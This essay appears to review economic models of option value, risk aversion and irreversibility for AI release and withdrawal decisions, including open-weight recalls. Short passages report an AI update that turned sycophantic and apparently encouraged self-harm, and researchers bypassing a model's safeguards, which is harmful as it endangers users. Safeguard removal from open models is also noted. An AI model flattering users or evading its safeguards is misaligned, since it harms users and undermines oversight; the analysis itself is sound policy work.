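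Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, drop the small steps. They model a firm or government agency trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI far more general than the systems of the time. They argue that the field has a history of abrupt reversals. In 1973 the Lighthill report persuaded British funders that AI had failed to deliver. The 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, ended in hundreds of bankruptcies. Work on deep learning revived the field from 2006.

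In their model, the profit that the firm could earn by launching its current system changes only when breakthroughs and backlashes, which arrive at random dates and vary randomly in size, move it up or down. Research costs a fixed amount per year, and after the launch a second series of shocks affects profits. The firm launches when the potential profit reaches a threshold that contains the same markup, β/(β − 1), as McDonald and Siegel's.

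More frequent or larger shocks can hasten or delay the launch. Gries and Naudé find that they hasten it if breakthroughs sufficiently outweigh backlashes. If success after launch looks likely enough, the firm may sell an early version that still has safety problems. The earlier launch is consistent with the bad news principle, because the average payoff has risen as well as the uncertainty.

The threshold rises with everything the firm has spent on research so far, as though that money were part of the cost of launching. This is questionable. The firm cannot recover the money by waiting, so by the usual reasoning about sunk costs it should not affect the launch date. If the threshold excluded past research spending, the firm would launch earlier.

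Gries and Naudé conclude that developing AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private firms, leaving it to governments and a few very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. They see an advantage in this, since a few developers could coordinate more easily and would have less reason to rush out an unsafe system. Their model shows how the launch date depends on the cost of research and the size of the shocks, but they don't give figures for either, so their conclusion about who can afford AGI rests on a judgement about how large these quantities are.

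### Patches and pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that develops AI models and makes repeated releases of two kinds. A patch, such as a lower price or extra training for a particular task, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a move to a new base model, is expensive and harder to reverse. The company privately observes the state of its technology and reputation. It patches when that state falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it rises to an upper one, and each release resets the state to a new level. Value matching and smooth pasting determine the triggers, as they determine V* in the simpler model.

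The company also decides how often to publish evaluations and safety findings, which outsiders use to judge its technology. Buhai shows that, if changing the publication schedule is cheap enough, the company does best to go quiet for a short, announced period near the points where it would otherwise be undecided. He predicts that companies will publish less just before major releases and that measured performance will then settle at one of two levels, depending on whether the release was a patch or a pivot. He also predicts that debt will hardly affect the timing of patches but may distort the timing of pivots, by an amount limited by the cost of reversing them.

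Buhai proposes to test these predictions with companies' release notes and evaluation reports, but the paper does not yet do so. Although the model concerns the company's own profits, the prediction about quiet periods matters to regulators if it is right, because outsiders would receive the least new information shortly before the releases that are hardest to undo.

### Where the formula fits AI badly

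The formula works best for an investment like an oil field, because oil has a daily market price and decades of records show how much that price varies. The harm from publishing a model's weights has no such price or record.

In the release example, the AI model is safe or harmful from the start, and only the developer's estimate of the probability of harm changes. That estimate stops changing once the developer has learned everything the available tests can show. In McDonald and Siegel's model, V never stops changing and the threshold stays constant. A developer who applied that threshold would still require benefits of twice the cost when there was nothing more to learn from the tests and the ordinary comparison of expected values would be correct.

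The size of the possible loss also differs. A firm that builds a factory can lose at most the I it spent, because V cannot fall below zero. Pindyck extends the model to a factory with running costs, but lets the firm shut it down for free whenever the price is too low. Nobody can shut down published weights. In the release example, a harmful model does 30 of harm to society in every period, regardless of what the developer paid to train or publish it. By the bad news principle, losses that can exceed I make the case for waiting stronger than the formula suggests.

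If investors can trade assets whose price moves exactly with V, the market supplies the discount rate, and the analyst can work out the value of waiting without knowing anyone's attitude to risk. Pindyck says such assets should exist for most commodities, but perhaps not for a new product unrelated to any existing one. No traded asset's price moves with the damage from a published model. The analyst can still choose a discount rate and calculate a threshold, but Pindyck notes that in such cases no theory shows which rate is correct unless the analyst makes restrictive assumptions about people's preferences.

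The most serious problem is that an analyst would have to guess the volatility, σ, because there is no record of how the social value of a published model has varied. With both rates at 4 per cent, a guess of 10 per cent gives a threshold of 1.4 times the cost, and a guess of 40 per cent gives 3.7. Anyone who wanted a particular answer about a release could probably find a defensible volatility that produced it.

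The model better fits a company deciding whether to rebuild its work around an AI system. The company's sunk cost is money, its gains are savings it can measure, and it can usually stop using the system if the gains disappear. Even so, it would be wise to calculate the threshold for several volatilities and treat the result as a range.

The two-period comparison for releasing model weights requires estimates of quantities that people can at least debate with evidence, namely the benefits lost during a delay, the harm a delay might prevent, and the chance that testers would find the harm in time.

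## How option value differs from risk aversion

The developer in the release example is risk neutral and still does better to wait. Many people who want to delay a release are instead risk averse, meaning they would give up a likely gain to avoid a small chance of a serious loss. Option value and risk aversion both favour keeping the weights private this year, so they are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different decisions once the year is over.

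### Four cases

Economists describe a risk-averse planner with a utility function, which gives each payoff a number for how much it matters to the planner. Suppose a planner in the release example assigns utilities of 10, 0 and −45 to payoffs of 10, 0 and −30, and the probability of harm is still 20 per cent. A period of publication still has an expected payoff of 2, but its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1.

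| Planner | Release now | Release next period, having learned nothing | Never release | Hold, learn the truth, release only if safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Risk averse | −2 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

Only a planner who will learn the truth before the second period can choose the plan in the last column. Without learning, the risk-neutral planner releases now and the risk-averse planner never releases. With learning, both hold and then release the model if it is safe. Both value this plan at 8 because they disagree only about how bad a payoff of −30 is, and this plan never leads to that payoff.

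If the planners expect to learn more by waiting, the risk-neutral planner delays releasing the weights by one period. The risk-averse planner, who would otherwise never release them, now has an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

A risk-averse planner who refuses to release the weights will keep refusing until the probability of harm falls below 18 per cent (10/55). A risk-neutral planner who holds them back is waiting for test results. If the testing budget disappeared the next day, the risk-neutral planner would have nothing to wait for and would release the weights at once, while the risk-averse planner would still refuse.

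Option value and risk aversion also lead to different choices when the tests are imperfect. For the risk-averse planner, waiting for the tests and publishing unless they find a harm is worth −1 + 9L, where L is the learning chance. This planner will therefore publish after a clean result if L is above one ninth. The risk-neutral planner waits for the same tests only if L is above one third. If L is one fifth, the risk-neutral planner publishes immediately, while the risk-averse planner waits and publishes if the results are clean.

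Anyone who calls for delay because of option value should be able to name what the delay might reveal. If they would still object to going ahead after all testing was finished, their objection rests on the odds of a bad outcome or on their attitude to risk.

### When the safe course is the irreversible one

Risk aversion favours the option with the less uncertain outcome, which is not always inaction. Suppose a government already relies on an AI system that brings 10 per period if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, with the same odds as before. Closing the system gives a certain payoff of 0, but its staff would then leave and it could never restart, even if the closure was meant to be temporary.

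If the government will learn nothing more, a risk-neutral government keeps the system, which is worth 4 over two periods. A risk-averse government values two more periods at −2, so it takes the irreversible step of closing the system at once.

Suppose that one more period of operation will reveal whether the system is harmful. Running it for that period and then closing it only if it is harmful is worth 2 + 8 = 10 to the risk-neutral government and −1 + 8 = 7 to the risk-averse one, so both keep it running. This preserves the option to go on using the system, but it carries a 20 per cent chance of losing 30 in the meantime. If learning is imperfect, the risk-averse government accepts that risk only if L is above two ninths.

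A country deciding whether to disperse its AI research teams could face the same conflict, because risk aversion might favour dispersing them while option value might favour keeping them together.

### When the prospect of learning reduces caution

In the release example, the prospect of learning doesn't make either planner more willing to commit today. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that this holds for every all-or-nothing choice in which the irreversible step settles everything that follows, whatever the planner's attitude to risk.

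The effect of better information is harder to determine when commitments can be partial. Epstein's general condition concerns the marginal effect of committing, or how much a little more commitment today changes the best result the planner can expect in the next period. That effect depends on what the planner will believe by then. Better information spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the marginal effect is a concave function of those beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average, so a planner who expects better information commits less today. If it is convex, the planner commits more. If it is neither, Epstein shows that some improvements in information raise commitment and others lower it.

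The release example satisfies the condition. Suppose the developer has a whole family of models and can publish any share of it in the first period, with payoffs in proportion. Let p be the probability of harm that the developer believes in by the second period. If p is below 25 per cent, the developer will publish the whole family then, so having published a little more earlier makes no difference. If p is above 25 per cent, the developer will regret whatever it has published. The marginal effect is therefore

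min(0, 10 − 40p)

This function is flat up to 25 per cent and then falls in a straight line, so it is concave. Without learning, p stays at 20 per cent and the marginal effect is 0. With full learning, the marginal effect is 0 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, or −6 on average. This is the quasi-option value of 6 from the original example, now counted as a loss from publishing early, and it outweighs the first-period gain of 2.

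Epstein obtains the same result for a planner who can pave over any share of a region's farmland. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they pave now, even if they are risk averse.

A person deciding how much to save behaves differently. In Epstein's example, someone spreads a fixed wealth over three periods, and the return on savings in the second period is uncertain. Spending is also irreversible, so the prospect of learning more about the return is a reason to spend less now. But better information will also help the person invest more wisely later, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes gambles over a given share of their wealth. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility, who gets the same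 extra satisfaction from every doubling of wealth. People with a coefficient below 1 save more when they expect to learn, while those with a coefficient above 1 save less.

The farmland and savings examples differ because paving today affects the next period only by limiting what the planner can choose, while spending today also makes the person poorer in the next period. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, slightly softens Epstein's conclusion. It argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

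Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied the question to harms that build up over time, such as those from greenhouse gases or asbestos. In their model, people consume a free good in two periods. The good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage in the second period is proportional to the total consumed, minus any early consumption that has decayed. Scientists may report on the good's toxicity before the second period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether people should consume less in the first period if they expect better science.

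Better science has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. People who will know more expect to choose better in the second period, so they worry less and consume more now. This wealth effect grows with risk aversion. But they will also adjust their choices to what scientists find, which makes their second-period position harder to predict now. Prudent people, meaning those who set more aside when the future becomes more uncertain, respond by consuming less now.

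The precautionary effect wins if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Writing v for second-period utility, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

For people with constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption c, the left side is (γ + 1)/c and the right side is 2γ/c, so the condition becomes γ < 1. At γ = 1, better science makes no difference, and above 1 it leads people to consume more of the suspect good today. The rule is exact if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if utility belongs to a common family that includes the constant-γ functions. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues show that better science can either raise or lower consumption today, depending on the case.

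They then add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When prudence is high enough, this reinforces precaution. In their numerical example with γ at 0.5, the scientists' report can move the probability of severe toxicity from 50 per cent to either 70 or 30. The prospect of that report cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the irreversibility, and from 10 to below 2 with it. When γ is 2, the two effects conflict, and better science can raise or lower consumption depending on the size of the improvement.

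Gollier and colleagues reported that published estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the data did not settle the question. Macroeconomists usually assume that γ is at least 1. If so, the prospect of learning about a harm that accumulates is often a reason to be less careful now.

This does not affect the release example, because the payoffs from its two periods are added together and an early release affects the second period only by removing a choice. It could matter when a society grows more dependent on an AI system every year and the eventual damage depends on how dependent it has become. A risk-averse government might then expand its use of the system because it expected to learn soon whether to cut back.

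### A model in which risk aversion does the work

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024. In its simplest model, a planner decides how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a probability δ of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. The planner maximizes

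e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u is utility, set so that death has a utility of zero. The best plan is to keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises to g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the value today is about 6. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and the planner should use the AI until the value of life rises from 6 to 10.

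| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The results depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient above 1, utility has a ceiling however much people consume, while extinction takes everything they have. A planner whose utility was proportional to consumption would run the AI forever, since 10 per cent growth always outweighs a 1 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, falls to 5. That is below 6, so the planner should not use the AI at all under any of the three coefficients. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

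In a second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. AI again raises growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Jones calculates that adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 35 per cent with a risk-aversion coefficient close to 1, below 4.9 per cent with a coefficient of 2, and below 1.9 per cent with a coefficient of 3. Even if AI brought infinite consumption, the limit at a coefficient of 2 would rise only to 7.1 per cent.

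Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI also halved the death rate from other causes, the limit would be 29 per cent at a coefficient of 2 and 26.5 per cent at 3, because the gain and the loss would both consist of years of life. Giving more weight to the distant future would then raise the limit above 90 per cent, because future people would also live longer, whereas it lowers the limit if AI does not lengthen lives.

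Jones's planner knows the risk exactly, so has nothing to learn. Suppose instead that the yearly risk in the first model is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent. A planner with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 who had to choose without knowing which would run the AI for about seven and a half years. A planner who could find out first would run it for 40 years if the risk were 1 per cent and not at all if it were 2. The informed planner's expected gain over never using AI would be about ten times as large, but the average chance of extinction would also be higher, at 16 per cent instead of 11. Option value is the gain from choosing with better knowledge, which can justify taking more risk as well as less.

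Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while research makes it safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds that option and 2 per cent growth when the AI is not running. This growth shortens the best period of use, in one case from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent is worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger reduction. The author later found an error in the code for the best length of pause, and reported in August 2025 that the corrected version favours pausing at some settings.

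This pause has no quasi-option value, because the risk falls by a known amount and the planner learns nothing that could change the decision. In Mensink and Requate's terms, the whole gain is pure postponement value.

Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that a person would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. Jones (2025) concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a nearly negligible long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner is patient and AI would bring fast growth.

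Jones suggested in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may accept gambles that the average person would refuse. Developers' tolerance for risk is therefore a poor guide to society's. Disagreements about what the next year's tests could reveal are easier to settle with evidence than disagreements about risk tolerance, because they don't depend on whose utility function is right.

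### Rules for when the probabilities are in doubt

Option value and risk aversion both require probabilities. Three other approaches to serious harm need fewer or none: the precautionary principle, maximin (choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad) and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities). The next table applies four rules to the release example. Its ambiguity-averse planner is otherwise risk neutral, believes that the probability of harm is between 10 and 30 per cent, and judges each plan by the least favourable probability in that range.

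| Rule | What the planner must supply | Choice without learning | Choice with full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Payoffs and probabilities | Release now | Hold, release if safe |
| Risk aversion | Payoffs, probabilities and a utility function | Never release | Hold, release if safe |
| Ambiguity aversion | Payoffs and a range of probabilities | Never release | Hold, release if safe |
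| Maximin | A list of possible payoffs | Never release | Hold or never release |

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) traces the distinction between known and unknown probabilities, which underlies ambiguity aversion, back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg used thought experiments to argue that this distinction affects people's choices. In the best-known one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities explains both choices. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), an ambiguity-averse agent objects to a wide spread of outcomes only when the probabilities are uncertain,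 whereas a risk-averse person dislikes gambles even at known odds.

Learning can reduce ambiguity by narrowing the range of probabilities. According to the OECD chapter, waiting can have quasi-option value even when nobody knows the probabilities, provided that it will reveal something about them. The main difficulty is choosing the range. The ambiguity-averse planner refuses to release without learning if the range is 10 to 30 per cent, but releases now if it is 15 to 24 per cent, and for a new kind of harm both ranges may be equally easy to defend. News can also widen the range, so an ambiguity-averse planner may turn down free information that a planner maximising expected value would never reject.

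Maximin avoids the problem of choosing a range, but it would stop a release that had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. It also makes most information worthless, since a test that might miss a harm leaves the worst outcome of a release unchanged. In the example, even with perfect tests, maximin ranks holding and never releasing equally because both have a worst payoff of 0, although holding will probably bring a gain of 10.

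A less extreme worst-case rule requires a bound on the unknown quantity. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe and a limit on how long development is delayed. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan therefore requires the promises to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out.

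In Gan's main scenario, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, no policy can guarantee both promises unless the regulator can rule out any productivity of safety research below 57 per cent of the central estimate. A policy that first devotes all of a developer's computing power to safety research, then resumes development on a delayed schedule, needs a bound at most 21 per cent higher than that minimum. At that bound, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If research turned out to be as productive as the central estimate, and the regulator knew it, the smallest loss to customers under such a policy would be 4.1 per cent. Better evidence is therefore valuable even to a regulator who uses no probabilities for safety research, because it raises the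 bound.

The precautionary principle is missing from the table because it does not determine a choice. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a valid reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A regulator needs only a credible threat of such damage to invoke the principle, but must then decide which measures are worth their cost. Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content", though they think it can still guide regulation.

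Gollier and Treich (2003) worked out the conditions under which the precautionary principle is efficient and connected precaution more closely to option value. In *Precautionary principle*, they name three effects that could justify the principle: the irreversibility effect, the precautionary effect (which depends on prudence), and ambiguity aversion. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic firms from foreign competition.

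Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, because there are risks on all sides. The government with the AI system, for example, could invoke precaution to close the system, which may be doing serious harm, or to keep it, because closing it would permanently destroy a valuable capacity. Sunstein also separates two meanings of irreversible harm. In one, a step is irreversible because it gives up flexibility that may be valuable later, which is the concern of option value. In the other, a loss is different in kind from anything people could receive in exchange, as when a species dies out. Learning more doesn't remove the objection to such a loss, so that objection can justify refusing an action permanently.

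### When nobody survives to learn

Option value depends on someone being there to use the information. Survivors of an ordinary disaster can withdraw the technology that caused it, but human extinction would leave no one to do so.

Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because both give each person a 10 per cent chance of dying. He notes that many people do not think the two should count the same. One reason is that extinction also means the loss of all future generations. Another is that survivors can learn from a disaster that kills only some people. Suppose a new technology is dangerous but nobody suspects it. If it kills a tenth of the population in its first year, the survivors will stop using it, and 10 per cent of people will have died. If it instead has a 10 per cent chance each year of killing everyone,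 probably nobody will die in the first year, and people will keep using it. After two years, the chance that everyone has died is 19 per cent.

Maximin cannot rank the options if every one of them could end in extinction, because their worst outcomes are then the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a choice when he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

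People also learn little about the size of a yearly risk by surviving it. Suppose again that the yearly risk of extinction from running an AI is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that it is 2 per cent falls only to about 47 per cent, and after 40 years to 40 per cent. Over those 40 years, the chance of extinction is 33 per cent at the lower risk and 55 per cent at the higher one.

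## Which AI choices can be undone

Extinction is permanent, but people can reverse most other choices about AI at a cost. The release example has so far treated publication as permanent. If we instead assume a finite transfer cost, K, we can calculate how low K must be for a developer to go ahead without waiting.

### The price of leaving

Suppose a developer can withdraw a released model before the second period at a loss of K, which includes the trouble to the model's users. The other numbers are unchanged, and L is again the chance that the developer discovers a real harm before the second period. Assume too that the developer learns equally fast whether or not the model is in use.

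Being able to leave helps only if the model is harmful and the developer finds out, which has a probability of 0.2 × L. The developer then pays K to avoid a loss of 30, so releasing now is worth

4 + 0.2 × L × (30 − K)

Holding is still worth 2 + 6L, because a developer who finds the harm before release pays nothing to avoid it. Holding is therefore better only if

L × K > 10

A developer who holds gives up the first period, worth 2 on average, but avoids a 0.2 × L chance of having to pay K to remove a harmful model. Holding is better when 0.2 × L × K exceeds 2. If K is above 30, the developer would do better to leave a harmful model in place than to pay. The release is then irreversible in practice, and holding is better when L exceeds one third, as before.

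| Cost of leaving (K) | Release now, full learning | Hold, full learning | Learning chance above which holding is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | None |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | None |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | None (equal at 100%) |
| 15 | 7 | 8 | 67% |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 50% |
| 30 or more | 4 | 8 | 33% |

So in this example, even perfect tests justify a delay only if leaving costs more than 10, the benefit of a safe model in one period. This cut-off depends on the probability of harm. At 24 per cent, the first period would be worth only 0.4 on average, and with perfect tests a transfer cost of 2 would be enough to make holding better. At 10 per cent, no transfer cost would be high enough to make holding better, even with perfect tests.

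A low K doesn't make every release acceptable. K measures only the loss from stopping, and stopping doesn't undo what happened in the first period. If a release is likely to do more harm than good in that period, the developer should hold it back even if K is zero.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company that runs a model on its own servers holds every copy and can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's evaluations and with the small group of users who tried it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become too eager to please, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive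 actions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update was easy to reverse because users had had it for only a few days and OpenAI still had the previous version. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong call, but option value can't be the reason, since the company did reverse it. The objection must be that the update was likely to do more harm than good while it was live. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators found the update encouraging self-harm. A rollback doesn't help anyone who has already acted on such advice.

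OpenAI had trouble withdrawing a model that people had been using for over a year. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company brought the model back for paying customers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or within days according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced a second retirement, it explained that some customers had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

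That retirement took effect on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then OpenAI had adjusted the personality of its newer models to suit these users, and only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The figure probably understates how attached people were, since it seems to include users of the free service, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. A week before the retirement, the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman conceded that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

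Business customers had more time to switch. GPT-4o remained available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface, and companies and schools could keep it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, set a date of 31 March for the standard versions. After a model is retired, any program that still calls it gets an error message, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, so a firm that has built a product on one version has to test a replacement before the deadline. Neither company has said what the change cost its customers.

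The GPT-4o episode bears on whether a company would withdraw a harmful model that its customers liked, although OpenAI's reason for removing the model was not a newly discovered harm. OpenAI thinks a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery in the April update. People may therefore like a model for the same quality that makes it harmful.

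A developer's reluctance to withdraw a model raises the effective transfer cost. If the transfer cost is only 4 but the developer withdraws only half the time after discovering a harm, the expected loss in the second period is the average of 4 and 30, or 17. If the same developer would reliably refuse to release a model already known to be harmful, holding is better whenever L exceeds 59 per cent. A transfer cost of 4 would never justify holding if the developer always withdrew.

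A government may also force a withdrawal. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered restrictions, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both for everyone but kept its other models available.

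Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers had had the model for three days before they lost it for 19, and it came back with the new filter.

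Withdrawing a hosted model is thus quick and complete, but it can be indiscriminate. It also seems to disrupt users more the longer the model has been in use. In April 2025 and June 2026, customers could return to what they had been using a few days before, whereas many GPT-4o users had built habits around the model. Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and all of them involved chatbots that had rivals. We can infer little from them about withdrawing a system that runs a hospital's records or a country's benefit payments.

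### Lost skills and abandoned alternatives

Switching away from such a system is also harder if people can no longer do the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that people who supervise AI systems tend to trust them too much. Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies the centres still performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth then fell from about 28 per cent to 22 per cent, according to figures published in a *Lancet* journal in 2025. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, and the figures don't show whether the doctors would recover their skill after some months without the system.

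Those doctors were still working without AI some of the time. An organisation that always uses AI will find out how much skill it has lost only when it has to switch the system off. Its managers are therefore likely to underestimate K, and more so the longer the system has worked well.

Abandoning a technology can also be expensive because nobody has developed the alternative. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century. Petrol won, and drivers began switching to electric cars in large numbers only recently, although scientists had linked petrol cars to air pollution by the 1950s. Reactors cooled with heavy water were initially cheaper to run than those cooled with ordinary water, and probably safer. But the US Navy chose ordinary water for its submarines, private companies followed, and the other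 designs fell behind.

Some switches went better. Governments forced manufacturers to replace the refrigerant freon and leaded petrol, but had supported research on the substitutes beforehand. In Gans's own model, firms can switch technology at any time without a fee. Switching is still costly because the alternative has received less research and is therefore worse. K can therefore rise even if every firm keeps its old skills.

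### Recalling published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that made the withdrawals above possible. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. People download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

Removing a model from the main websites still creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though motivated people can find copies elsewhere. The transfer cost K can represent this kind of partial recall. If a takedown costs nothing but prevents only half of the later harm, a developer who discovers that a published model is harmful still loses 15 in the second period. The loss is the same as if K were 15, so holding is better when L exceeds two thirds. If a takedown prevented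 only a tenth of the harm, the loss would be 27 and the threshold 37 per cent, close to that for an irreversible release.

Google partly withdrew its Gemma models in November 2025, after one of them generated a false claim about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. It removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said that Gemma was not meant for consumers' factual questions. Developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other applications. The senator said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but if that figure is a count of downloads, the number of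 people is smaller, since one person can download a model many times.

Updates have the same limitation as recalls. A company that hosts a model can fix it for every user, but the publisher of an open model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. Users can also remove the publisher's safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, people have altered thousands of open text models for that purpose, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They conclude that technical protection can at best make such changes laborious.

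A developer therefore has to do most safety work before publishing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material from the training data prevents malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. The method isn't dependable yet. Casper and colleagues report good results for biological knowledge in some models, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed.

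### How much one more open model adds

The harm from a release also depends on what people can already download. Analysts call the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose marginal risk. OpenAI estimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b by comparing it with other open models. On tests of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points lower than the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

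In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended to the White House that the government monitor the risks of open-weight AI models without restricting their publication (NTIA, 2024). It did so partly because it lacked evidence, which it preferred to collect first. The agency wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

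This was a form of holding, since the government kept the option to restrict publication later. But publishing a model is harder to reverse than restricting it, so while the government waited, it lost that option for each model that developers published. How much this mattered depended on how dangerous those models were, and the agency admitted that it had little insight into future models.

Low marginal risk is not enough to justify a release, because an existing open model also reduces the marginal benefit, so the analyst has to estimate both. Suppose a similar model is already public, and publishing another adds 2 per period if it is safe, instead of 10, and does 6 of harm if it is harmful, instead of 30. Because both numbers are a fifth of what they were, holding is still better whenever L exceeds one third, although a mistake now does less harm. If the additional harm were only 3, publishing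 at once would be better however good the tests were. If the additional benefit were only 1, the developer would not publish at all without further evidence.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten successive releases raised the yearly probability of a serious attack by half a percentage point, a regulator who blocks only increases of a full point would allow all ten, and the probability would rise by five points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection to judging releases by marginal risk. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing the risk from each release with the risk on a fixed date as well as with that of the latest models. Waiting also protects less if other developers would soon publish an equivalent model.

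### The options that openness creates

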